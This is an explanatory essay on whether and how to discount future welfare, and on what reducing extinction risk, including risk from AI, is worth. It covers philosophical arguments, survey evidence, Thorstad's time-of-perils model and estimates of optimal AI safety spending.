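Even if partiality can justify giving later harms less weight, it mostly permits this without requiring it. Parents may buy their child an expensive present instead of donating the money, but they may also choose a cheaper one and donate the difference. Mogensen thinks we must favor close relatives somewhat, but that most of the favoritism people consider acceptable is optional. A generation that discounted later harms at a rate close to zero would therefore do little wrong.

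### Special obligations to people closer in time

Lloyd defends the stronger view that closeness in time strengthens some duties even when kinship plays no part. In one example, a woman trapped in a bunker can disarm only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 in 70 years. Many people have told Lloyd that she should save the 5,000.

Lloyd explains this by looking at which events each person can still influence. The woman and the residents of the first town can both affect almost everything that will happen from next week on. By the time their missile is due, the residents of the second town will no longer be able to change the preceding 70 years. Lloyd suggests that sharing responsibility for the same stretch of the future can create special obligations, as friendship does. This would not justify discounting people who are far away in space,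 because in Lloyd's geometry, everyone the woman could save at a given moment has the same overlap with her, wherever they are.

But the bunker case is weak evidence. Lloyd asks readers to assume that both towns are equally easy to picture, but people may still suspect that someone will evacuate the second town during those 70 years. The explanation also applies only between people who can have moral duties, so it gives no reason to prefer a baby alive today to a baby born in 2126. Lloyd accepts this, and accepts that our duties to beings without moral agency may be weaker. A government could not use the argument to justify one discount rate for an entire population.

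Lloyd also rejects a constant rate. At 1% a year, saving one person today would be better than saving a billion people in about 2,100 years, which he finds extremely implausible. Like Mogensen, he concludes that the weight must level off above zero, because we owe something to everyone, whether or not we have a special relationship with them.

Weights that level off can lead people to reverse their plans. With the minimum in the table above, saving 150 people in 525 years is better than saving 100 people in 500 years, because the two groups have almost the same weight per person. But 500 years later, the 100 people are in immediate danger and each of the 150 counts for only half as much as each of the 100, so it becomes better to save the 100. The philosopher John Broome considers policies that foreseeably conflict in this way irrational. Mogensen replies that the people deciding in 500 years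 will be different people with different loyalties, so it isn't irrational for them to disagree with us.

Lloyd argues that even one person's duties can change in this way. A man married to an archaeologist may have good reason to tie his charitable foundation permanently to her museum, even if he knows he will later marry a cancer researcher and want to fund her work. By the same logic, a generation that discounts in this way may have reason to bind its successors.

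### What the public thinks

Cropper and colleagues asked about 3,000 American households in 1990 and 1991 to choose between programs that would save lives at different times. One question offered 100 lives now or 200 lives in 25 years. The researchers used the answers to estimate how many future lives the median respondent considered equal to one life today:

| Years until the lives are saved | Lives equal to one life today | Implied yearly rate |
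|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 44 | 3.8% |

The rate falls over longer time spans, as it would if people favored nearer generations. Part of the decline may come from differences between the samples, since the 5- and 10-year questions went to a national sample and the others to people in Maryland and the Washington area. Opinions also varied widely. On the 100-year question, 47% preferred saving 100 people now to saving 7,000 later, while about 10% preferred saving fewer people later to saving more now.

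Much of this discounting was probably not pure time preference. Among respondents in the Washington area who always chose to save lives in the present, 31% said that technology would provide ways to save people in the future, and 15% said that the future is uncertain. Another 32% said that people should live day by day, which comes closer to valuing later lives less. People with children at home discounted lives more over periods of 25 years or longer, perhaps because they wanted to protect their children while they were young.

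The psychologist Shane Frederick then found that the answer depends on how the question is asked. In his 2003 survey of 401 people, which Lloyd discusses, 64% said that a death from pollution next year and a death from pollution 100 years from now were equally bad. 80% preferred saving 100 people in each of three generations to saving 300 in this one. But when Frederick asked how many lives a program would have to save 100 years from now to match saving 100 this year, the median answer was 324. This implies an annual discount rate of about 1.2%, with about three future lives equal to one present life, compared with 44 to one in Cropper and colleagues' survey.

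Lloyd argues that these results are compatible with widespread support for discounting. People can believe that two deaths are equally bad and still think that they have a stronger duty to prevent the earlier one. Those who spread the benefit over three generations may simply have cared about equality. In another of Frederick's questions, 54% preferred saving 100 people now and 50 in 25 years to saving 55 now and 105 later, even though this saved ten fewer people and was less equal. Frederick suspected that people take the mere offer of a trade between present and future lives as a hint that they should discount. The choice of question can change the exchange rate more than tenfold, so even a government that wanted to defer to the public could not get a value of ρ from such surveys.

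### Setting future people aside without discounting

The person-affecting view offers a separate reason to give the distant future less weight. It counts only the effects of our choices on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose, so preventing someone from being born harms nobody on this view. The impersonal view also counts the welfare of people whose existence depends on the choice. Both views are compatible with a rate of pure time preference (ρ) of zero.

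If a catastrophe in 2100 kills a woman born in 2026, her death counts for 48% as much as a death in 2026 at a ρ of 1%. On the person-affecting view with no discounting, it counts in full because she already exists. If the catastrophe also prevents someone from being conceived after 2100, the happiness that person would have had in 2150 counts for nothing on that view, whereas discounting alone would give it 29% of its full weight.

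Pure time preference also affects people who are already alive. *"Future generations" are already here* (2012), a Crooked Timber post, points out that at a pure time preference rate (ρ) of 3%, the lifetime welfare of people over 50 counts twice as much as their children's and four times as much as their grandchildren's. The person-affecting view has no bias of this kind against the young. This is one reason some people use it without discounting, for example to argue that early superintelligence would benefit everyone alive today.

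In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. Big decisions about energy or climate change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few centuries everyone alive may owe their existence to the decision. The philosopher Duncan Purves, whom Lloyd also discusses, uses this to defend a kind of discounting. He argues that the further ahead people live, the more likely they are to owe their existence to our choice, so as long as their lives are worth living, they have less reason to complain about the harm it does them. Surveys have the same ambiguity. In *Older people may place less moral value on the far future*, a survey that Rethink Priorities ran for the charity evaluator SoGive, respondents leaned toward putting present people first, and older respondents did so more strongly. They may have been discounting later welfare, or they may have thought that people who do not exist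 yet have no claim on us.

The difference matters most for extinction. Parfit asked readers to compare a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the second war kills 80 million more. On the person-affecting view, the extra loss is mainly those 80 million deaths. On the impersonal view, it also includes all later generations. With a ρ of 1% and constant population and welfare, their entire future is worth only about 100 years of present welfare. With a ρ of zero, every year that humanity would have survived has full weight.

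## Does the chance of extinction itself justify discounting the future?

A planner who gives everyone's welfare equal weight still has one reason to discount later benefits, which is that nobody may be alive to receive them. At Stern's extinction hazard of 0.1% a year, a benefit planned for 1,000 years from now loses 63% of its expected value, even if ρ is zero.

The economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi proposed a test of impartiality that leads to the same weights. They imagined someone who chooses for a whole society and has an equal chance of being any of its members. The test fails if there may be infinitely many future generations, because any equal chance above zero, added up over infinitely many people, exceeds one. If there is an extinction hazard, we can instead give people equal chances on the condition that their generation comes to exist, so that each person's weight is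 the probability that humanity survives until then. The weights have a finite total unless the population keeps growing faster than the hazard reduces its chance of existing. With a hazard of 0.1% a year, for example, the total would be infinite if the population grew by 0.2% a year forever.

Unlike pure time preference, these weights depend on a forecast. If we learned that humanity was certain to last another 1,000 years, everyone living in that period would count in full.

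Some estimates of the risk are much higher than Stern's. Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by that date. Even 20% a century comes to only 0.22% a year, far below the rates governments use to discount money. But the risk compounds over long periods, leaving humanity an 11% chance of surviving 1,000 years and about one chance in five billion of surviving 10,000.

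### When policy can change the hazard

This kind of discounting works for dangers that nobody can influence, such as a gamma-ray burst from a nearby star, but it goes wrong when the decision would change the hazard itself. Suppose a program would permanently halve a hazard of 0.1% a year. Humanity's expected future would double from 1,000 to 2,000 years. A planner who keeps discounting at 0.1% and asks only whether the program improves life in any given year will find no benefit, because the program changes only the chance of reaching that year. A planner who counts the extra chance of survival but still discounts it at 0.1% will find a gain of 167 years instead of 1,000, because extinction risk is then counted twice, once in the chance of survival and once in the discount rate. The correct method is to add up the chances of surviving to each year, with and without the program, and compare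 the totals.

The hazard also applies only to benefits that extinction would wipe out. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, points out that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, who might live with the effects of our greenhouse gases for a very long time. Other species would probably outlive a pathogen that killed every human. Discounting these effects by the full probability of any existential catastrophe would give them too little weight.

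### Thorstad's model

Comparing survival with and without a program gives a surprising result if the hazard never falls. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows this with a model that he takes from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. A century counts only if humanity survives to the end of it, so this century contributes (1 − *r*)*v* to the expected value of the future, the next contributes (1 − *r*)²*v*, and so on:

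value of the future = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If the extinction risk *r* is 20% a century, the whole future is worth four times as much as one century. If *r* is 0.1% a century, the future is worth 999 centuries. Stern's 0.1% a *year* is about 9.5% a century, which makes the future worth 9.5 centuries.

A program that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged raises the chance of surviving the century by *fr*. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus an expected *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for later ones, which add up to *v*/*r*. The program is therefore worth *fr* times *v*/*r*, or *fv*.

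The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. In a more dangerous world, halving the risk is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth half a century, and so is halving it from 2% to 1%. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century. A cut of one percentage point, however, is worth less when the risk is higher. It is worth 0.5*v* at a risk of 2% and 0.05*v* at a risk of 20%.

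These values are still large. With eight billion people alive, a century contains 800 billion years of life, so 0.05*v* is 40 billion years, or 500 million lives of 80 years each. But the model rules out the claim that even a minute reduction in risk is worth more than anything else we could do, because a program that removed a trillionth of this century's risk would be worth less than one year of life.

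Nick Bostrom has made the kind of claim that the model rules out, arguing that if Earth could support a billion people for a billion years, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) objects that Bostrom's reduction applies to the risk over the entire billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to stay below about two in a million in each of ten million centuries, which no one now knows how to achieve.

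Reducing one danger also achieves less when others remain. Thorstad's example is a $250 billion biosecurity program that Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie assessed in 2017. They assumed that it would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its level, and that humanity would otherwise last a million years with ten billion people. If biological risk is 2% a century, the program costs about $0.13 for each year of life saved. If all dangers together pose a risk of 20% a century, something else will probably end humanity long before the million years are up, and the cost rises to $50. If the program lowers the risk only in this century, the cost is $250, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. With Millett and Snyder-Beattie's lowest estimate of biological risk, the cost is about $3 million.

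### Longer-lasting cuts and more valuable centuries

Even a program that cut a 20% risk by a tenth in every century to come would be worth only about 0.56*v*. Cutting the risk by nine-tenths forever would be worth 45*v*, but it is hard to think of anything we could do today that would have that effect. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to benefits that last for different lengths of time and to risks that change.

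Future centuries may also be worth more than this one. *High risk, low reward*, the published version of Thorstad's paper, calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth in that case. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, the cut is worth 0.5*v* at a constant risk of 20% per century and 50*v* at 0.2%. If value grows with the cube of time, as it might if humanity spread through space in all directions at a steady speed, the cut is worth about 60*v* at a risk of 20% and 75 million *v* at 0.2%. Thorstad doubts that such an expansion would begin soon or continue for long, partly because demographers expect the human population to shrink.

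*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* is more hopeful, arguing that very advanced technology might create enormous welfare in a short time, so humanity could have a great deal to lose even if it were certain to die out eventually. The simple model misses this possibility, but accounting for it doesn't clearly favor reducing risk. As the paper concedes, it might favor speeding up the development of space instead.

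### What a time of perils would change

The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century then yields *v* plus a future with an expected value of 999*v*. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is therefore worth 10*v*, 200 times as much as when the risk is 20% in every century.

The perilous period has to be short, however. This is the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%, if the risk stays at 20% until the period ends:

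| Length of the perilous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2*v* | 20*v* | 200*v* |
| 2 centuries | 1.6*v* | 16*v* | 160*v* |
| 5 centuries | 0.9*v* | 8.3*v* | 82*v* |
| 10 centuries | 0.4*v* | 2.8*v* | 27*v* |
| 50 centuries | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

*High risk, low reward* compares this to a person who faces a 20% chance of dying every day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever happens on the first day, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

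Thorstad thinks that a short perilous period followed by very low risk is unlikely. People who consider the present dangerous usually blame powerful new technologies, but future technologies will be more powerful still, so they need a separate reason to expect safety. The astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would become wiser, and Ord expects it to develop virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains how these changes would make risk fall so far and so soon. For a country with 5% of the world's population, he argues, uniting the world would raise the government's stake in reducing risk at most twentyfold. He adds that voters would probably reject a government that was much more patient than they were. The first reply is imprecise, because a government with twenty times as much at stake could reduce risk by much more or much less than a factor of twenty.

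Thorstad's case against relying on space settlement is stronger. Colonies on other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates that all natural dangers together pose a risk of only one in 10,000 over the next century. Most of the one-in-six total risk he estimates comes from engineered pathogens and from AI systems with goals that conflict with ours, and a colony on Mars would offer little protection from either. Distances between stars might protect people better, but settling many star systems would take millennia. Thorstad also doubts Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument that growing wealth will reduce the risk.

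*High risk, low reward* sets aside one of the most common arguments for a time of perils, that advanced AI will end it. On this view, AI that shares human goals would prevent anyone from developing hostile AI and deal with the other dangers too. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* quotes one researcher who thinks humanity is more than 50% likely to reach a secure state like this, with the yearly risk approaching zero within a few centuries.

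Rethink Priorities break the argument into 18 premises, such as that AI will be able to solve the other existential risks and that the future it protects will be good, including for animals. They suggest that a credence below 1% in all 18 together would be reasonable. Long lists of premises can mislead, though. If 18 independent premises each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 15%, and at 75% each, it would be 0.6%. But these premises are not independent, since an AI able to prevent engineered pandemics could probably prevent nuclear war as well. Rethink Priorities also accept that the argument may not need all of them.

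Even a small chance that extinction risk will fall may make reducing it now much more valuable. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something, perhaps AI or space settlement, will secure humanity's long-term survival. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the risk drops from 20% to 0.1% per century after this century and a 95% chance that it never drops. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth about 0.55*v*, eleven times what it would be worth if the risk were certain never to drop. If the risk might instead drop to one in a million per century, even a 1% chance of that would make the same reduction worth 100*v*. Nearly all of this value comes from a scenario that we think has only a 1% chance of being true. Expected value calculations allow this, but as Rethink Priorities point out, some theories of rational choice give small probabilities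 less weight.

### Why an uncertain hazard means a falling discount rate

Nobody knows the true hazard, and this uncertainty changes the discount rate even if the hazard itself is constant. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that Stern's 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. Suppose 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely to be right. We should then average the chances of survival, for the same reason that Weitzman averaged present values instead of discount rates:

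| Years from now | Survival at 0.1% a year | Survival at 0.01% a year | Average | Implied yearly discount rate at that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.055% |
| 100 | 90% | 99% | 95% | 0.053% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 64% | 0.036% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 61% | 31% | 0.011% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 37% | 18% | 0.010% |

The rate falls because the longer people survive, the more likely it is that the hazard was low from the start. If people are still around in 1,000 years, the chance that the hazard was 0.1% all along drops from 50% to 29%, and after 5,000 years it is about 1%. If the hazard changed at random from one century to the next, surviving one century would not be evidence about the hazard in the next, and the rate would stay at about 0.054%.

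Transition risks do not recur. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the economist Talbot Page, who observed that a hypothesis about a possible catastrophe is either true or false, so there is only one trial. If superintelligent AI turns out to be impossible, or if humanity survives its arrival, the danger from its arrival will be over. A single 10% risk reduces the value of everything that comes later by 10%, however far away it is, whereas a 10% risk in every century reduces the value of what happens after 1,000 years by 65%.

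A falling discount rate gives the distant future much more weight, but it does not by itself refute Thorstad. In his model, halving this century's risk is worth half a century's value at any constant hazard, even if we don't know what that hazard is. Unless the value of each century rises, halving the risk can be worth much more only if there is some chance that the risk is high now but will be low later. One-off dangers fit that description, so the disagreement about AI matters more here than the disagreement between Stern and Ng.

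### The paradox of doom

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that people who come to think extinction is more likely will become more impatient, and therefore less willing to invest in preventing it. In their model, everyone dies together with probability *M* in each period. If that does not happen, each person dies separately with probability *m*, whatever their age. The risk of death is people's only reason to discount the future.

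Selfish people treat the risk of extinction (*M*) and their individual risk of death (*m*) alike, because either would end their lives. They multiply the value of a benefit by (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*) for each period they wait. People who care about their descendants as much as themselves discount less for their own deaths, because their children will enjoy the benefit instead. If births exactly replace deaths, they multiply only by 1 − *M*. Growiec and Prettner also consider the perspective of a "selfish gene", for which births only partly make up for deaths because a child carries only about half of each parent's genes. In all three cases, births do not offset the risk of extinction.

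Suppose the yearly chance of individual death is 1.5% and people raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 1% a year. Selfish people's discount rate rises from about 1.6% to 2.5%. Altruists' discount rate rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, and the weight they give to a benefit in 50 years drops from 95% to 61%. Altruists would therefore have less reason to plant forests or build sea walls for their grandchildren.

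The argument is weaker when extended to preventing extinction, because *M* is fixed in the model and nobody can lower it. Growiec and Prettner accept that their conclusion fails if people believe a particular measure will work, such as a pause in developing dangerous AI. They present this as an exception, but it covers most of the cases that matter, because people rarely pay for protection they expect to fail.

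How long the danger lasts determines whether a higher risk weakens the case for an effective measure. If the annual risk is constant, halving it permanently adds 1,000 years to humanity's expected future when the risk is 0.1% a year but only 100 years when it is 1%, so the paradox holds. Halving it for a single year adds half a year in both cases. But if the danger will end after 50 years and the world will then be safe, halving the risk until then raises the chance of survival by 2.4 percentage points at 0.1% a year and by 17 points at 1%, which makes prevention about seven times as valuable at the higher risk.

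A higher annual risk of extinction can still be a reason to prefer faster measures. If the risk is 1% a year, there is a 39% chance that humanity will die out before a program that takes 50 years can start to work.

Growiec and Prettner also suggest that their paradox explains why governments spend so little on preventing extinction. But they say that governments behave as if the risk were close to zero, and a risk that governments ignore cannot make them impatient. The explanation could become relevant if more people took the risk seriously, though Growiec and Prettner derive the effect from their equations and do not test whether people who fear extinction plan less for the future.

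## How much is it worth spending now if ordinary discounting is kept?

Discounting does not greatly weaken the case for preventing a catastrophe that may come within ten or twenty years. Even at 7% a year, the highest rate that US agencies use, a benefit ten years away keeps about half its value. Economists can therefore estimate the value of near-term protection using the discount rates and values for human life that governments apply to road safety, without counting later generations.

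The value of a statistical life is the sum governments assign to preventing one expected death. It comes from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. US agencies use roughly that figure.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) applies it to AI. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the roughly $85,000 the US economy produces per person in a year. Spread over two decades, this comes to $5,000 a year, or a little over 5% of gross domestic product (GDP). That is the value of removing the whole risk, so a program that removed a tenth of it would be worth a tenth as much.

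Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and cost the United States nearly 4% of GDP in lost economic activity. If a 0.3% risk justified that loss, a 1% risk of extinction would seem to justify a larger one. Jones accepts that the comparison is loose. Nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount, and 1.3 million Americans died despite it.

### From small risks to everyone dying at once

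A 1% risk is a hundred times as large as the risks economists usually use to estimate the value of a life. Few people could pay $10 million to escape certain death, so the amount they will pay per unit of risk must fall as the risk grows. Jones's formal model allows for this, because in it each dollar people give up reduces their welfare more as their consumption falls.

The economist Judith Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk* that the calculation treats extinction as the sum of eight billion separate deaths, and society may not value it that way. For a purely selfish person, though, a 1% chance of dying is equally bad whether or not everyone else dies too. Adding up the value each person places on their own survival is therefore a reasonable measure of what people alive today would lose, but it leaves out whatever else is bad about extinction, such as the loss of all later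 generations.

Chevalier also looks at what governments have paid to avoid extinction, using asteroid defense as a test case. The United States spent at most about $3 billion over roughly a decade, which may have permanently halved the danger. On Chevalier's rough figures, that implies a value of $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of what Jones assumes. Part of the gap arises because the calculation treats a "city-killer" asteroid hitting the US as if it would kill the country's whole population. Excluding these smaller asteroids raises the implied value to about $1.2 million, still well below Jones's figure.

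This does not show that people care less about extinction than about car accidents. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of Americans said asteroid defense should be a top priority for NASA. Voters may be unable to judge whether spending on such a small risk is adequate. Governments also have a reason to let others pay, because a country that deflects an asteroid protects everyone. Research that makes AI safer also benefits every country. A country that instead slows its own AI industry may see rivals take more risks.

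### What Jones's model recommends

In the formal model, people spend part of their income on safety for ten years and consume the rest. At the end of the period, either everyone dies or everyone lives on. A planner chooses the yearly spending, *x*, that maximizes:

*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β × *V*

Here *y* is income, *u* is the welfare people get from consumption, and δ(*x*) is the chance of extinction if they spend *x*. *V* is the welfare of their remaining lives, and β discounts it by 1% a year. Spending is at its best level when another dollar lowers welfare from consumption by as much as it raises expected welfare from survival. The model assumes that companies will build advanced AI, unlike Jones's 2024 model of how long to run risky AI.

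The answer depends on how δ falls as spending rises. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% without spending, and half of it cannot be removed at any price. Spending equal to one year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part, and each further year's worth would remove half of what is left of that part. With η at 2, Jones finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

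The first column of figures below gives the published results. The other two compare total cost with the value of the risk removed, at $85,000 of GDP per person and $10 million per life:

| Assumptions | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Total cost per person | Value of risk removed per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | $134,000 | $33,000 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | $71,000 | $11,000 |
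| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | $197,000 | $80,000 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% | $50,000 | $7,000 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% | $61,000 | $7,000 |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | $173,000 | $38,000 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | $251,000 | $132,000 |

In every row, the recommended spending costs more than it is worth by the model's own value of life, apparently because of a mismatch of units. Jones values the rest of a person's life at about 120 years of consumption, after allowing for the ten-year wait. The formula compares this with the cost of one year of spending, but the spending continues for ten years.

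Counting all ten years of cost reduces optimal spending in the baseline to zero, because the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. Spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. The optimal yearly amount is 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 5%, and 15.8% at a risk of 10%. These two risk levels are the median answers that AI researchers gave in a large survey, depending on how the question was worded. There is therefore still a case for very large spending if one accepts those estimates, but not at the 1% risk that Jones presents as a cautious assumption, unless spending is more effective than in the baseline.

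Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in 33% of the runs, typically because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. These runs use the same formula, so they understate how often the best choice is to spend nothing. In a January 2026 interview for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026), Jones still cited the results and argued for spending at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

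In the model, future generations add to *V*. Jones adds one generation as large as the present population and counts each of its lives as twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, since these people would have their whole lives ahead of them. This triples the value of survival and raises the published optimum from 15.8% to 29.5%. With all ten years of cost included, adding one generation raises the optimum from zero to 2.7%, and adding ten would raise it to about 24%. On the baseline assumptions, a planner who thinks the risk is only 1% can therefore justify heavy spending, but only by valuing future generations.

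### How much safety the first billions buy

The assumption about how effective spending is matters as much as the size of the risk, and there is little evidence for it. Jones guesses how much spending an entire year's GDP would reduce the risk, then extrapolates down to the first dollar. In the baseline case, this implies that $1 billion lowers the risk of extinction by about one in nine million. The first billion could easily do far more, because funders can start with the most promising projects, or it could do nothing if nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe.

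More detailed models have the same problem. In Gan's model of how a laboratory divides its computing power, moving some from customers to safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%. That result depends on an assumed relationship between safety research and risk, which nobody has been able to measure.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose that the US government fund better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. Most of this would go toward preventing pandemics, and at most $10 billion toward AI.

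They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They derive a combined risk of 17% over the next century, or 1.85% per decade, from Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Since such an event would kill at least five in nine people, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, which is ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

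Shulman and Thornley assume that the package would lower the ten-year risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the package's cost.

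They think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the ratio exceeds 20. But if the catastrophe were a century away, the $1.27 trillion would shrink to about $1.5 billion at 7%, far less than the package costs.

The 0.1-point reduction is also a judgment. Shulman and Thornley suggest that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of the possible worlds that fit what we know about ours. On Jones's baseline curve, $400 billion would lower the risk by less than 0.005 points, so they assume a reduction more than 20 times as large. Part of the difference is reasonable, because their package tackles three dangers and they chose its measures for cost-effectiveness. Even at a 7% discount rate and the lowest value of life,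 the package would break even if it removed about one-thirtieth of the risk they estimate.

### Probabilities that nobody can check

Both calculations rely on experts' guesses about events that have never happened. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who discussed Jones's paper at a conference, doubts that surveys of AI researchers can supply the missing probabilities. His *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* lists overconfidence and sensitivity to wording among the possible biases. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers when the questions changed slightly.

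Shulman and Thornley can partly avoid such guesses for pandemics because there is a historical record to draw on, as there is not for AI. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have occurred about once a century, and Covid-19 cost the US a total of $16 trillion by one estimate. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures in their package would cost.

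Uncertainty about the probabilities could be a reason to spend either more or less now. Lashkari notes that people who dislike unknown odds may prefer to plan for the worst probability they find plausible, which would raise spending. But people will learn more about the danger as they use AI, which may be a reason to hold some money back until they know which measures work.

### Why governments may not need to count the far future

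About 80% of the years of American life the package would save belong to people already alive. Counting only those people, Shulman and Thornley put the benefit at $517 billion, still more than the cost. A government could therefore adopt the package even if it took a strict person-affecting view.

Shulman and Thornley also object that an appeal to the far future would justify almost any sacrifice today for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. Governments would have to raise taxes, cut pensions and medical care, and delay useful technologies. Voters would reject these policies, and Shulman and Thornley think voters would be entitled to do so.

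In their view, little would be lost by stopping at the measures that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports, because the best measures against extinction also save many present lives. Further measures would achieve less, partly because they would reduce some of the same risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then destroys humanity, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance reduces the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but halving the other afterward reduces it by only 0.25.

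This example supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. The second measure is still half as effective as it would be alone, and someone who cares about all future generations would gladly pay for it. If the risk from AI stayed at several percent after governments had funded everything that passed the ordinary test, the two approaches would still lead to very different budgets.

Shulman and Thornley see a role for concern about the far future in one area, which is funding refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Refuges would save few people alive today, so they fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But governments can also count what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If Americans would give an average of $5 each year for the sake of future generations, that would fund $1.65 billion of refuges a year.

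### Several catastrophes at once

A program to prevent one disaster may pass a cost-benefit test on its own but fail once the government has paid to prevent others. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show this with an example of two disasters that will both strike on a known date unless prevented. Each would halve consumption, η is 2, and there is no discounting.

If only one disaster threatened, people would give up 33% of their consumption to prevent it. When both threaten, they would give up 40% to prevent either one, because the other disaster will make them poor and consumption is worth more to poor people. But they would give up only 60% to prevent both, not 80%. If preventing each disaster costs 35% of consumption, each project looks worthwhile when judged separately. But after paying for one, people would give up only 33% of their remaining consumption to prevent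 the other, so they do best to prevent only one.

Martin and Pindyck sum up the rule as "benefits add, costs multiply". It also applies to small projects if there are enough of them. If preventing each of a large number of disasters is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, society should prevent only 17 of them when η is 2, and only nine when η is 3. A government also cannot simply start with the most valuable project. In one example with three disasters, the best plan is to carry out the two less valuable projects and skip the most valuable one. When Martin and Pindyck applied the method to seven real dangers, including pandemics, nuclear terrorism and floods, the best set to prevent changed with both η and the rate of pure time preference, as Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* illustrates.

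These disasters leave survivors. A second danger that could kill everyone would instead lower the value of preventing the first, as in Thorstad's biosecurity example.

The problem also depends on scale. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about 0.13% of US GDP a year, too little to change the value of other programs noticeably. But three programs that each took 15.8% of people's remaining income would leave them with 60% of their original income, so no government could sensibly assess those programs one at a time.

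### What the world spends

The best available estimate of total AI safety spending, from the wiki page *Safety Spending at Scale*, is between $700 million and $1.25 billion in 2025 across companies, philanthropists, governments and universities. The figure is rough, partly because safety work is hard to separate from ordinary AI development. Philanthropic funding seems to be growing quickly. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the grantmaker Longview directed over $60 million to the field in 2025, more than twice its 2024 total, and Macroscopic Ventures planned to give $100 million in 2026.

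Jones's minimum of 1% of US GDP is 250 to 440 times total safety spending in 2025. It is similar to what the US spends on limiting climate change, which Lashkari puts at 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP. It is also more than half of the $581 billion that Goldman Sachs projects for AI investment in the US in 2026, out of $1 trillion worldwide. Safety spending at the 2025 level is roughly one dollar for every thousand invested in AI.

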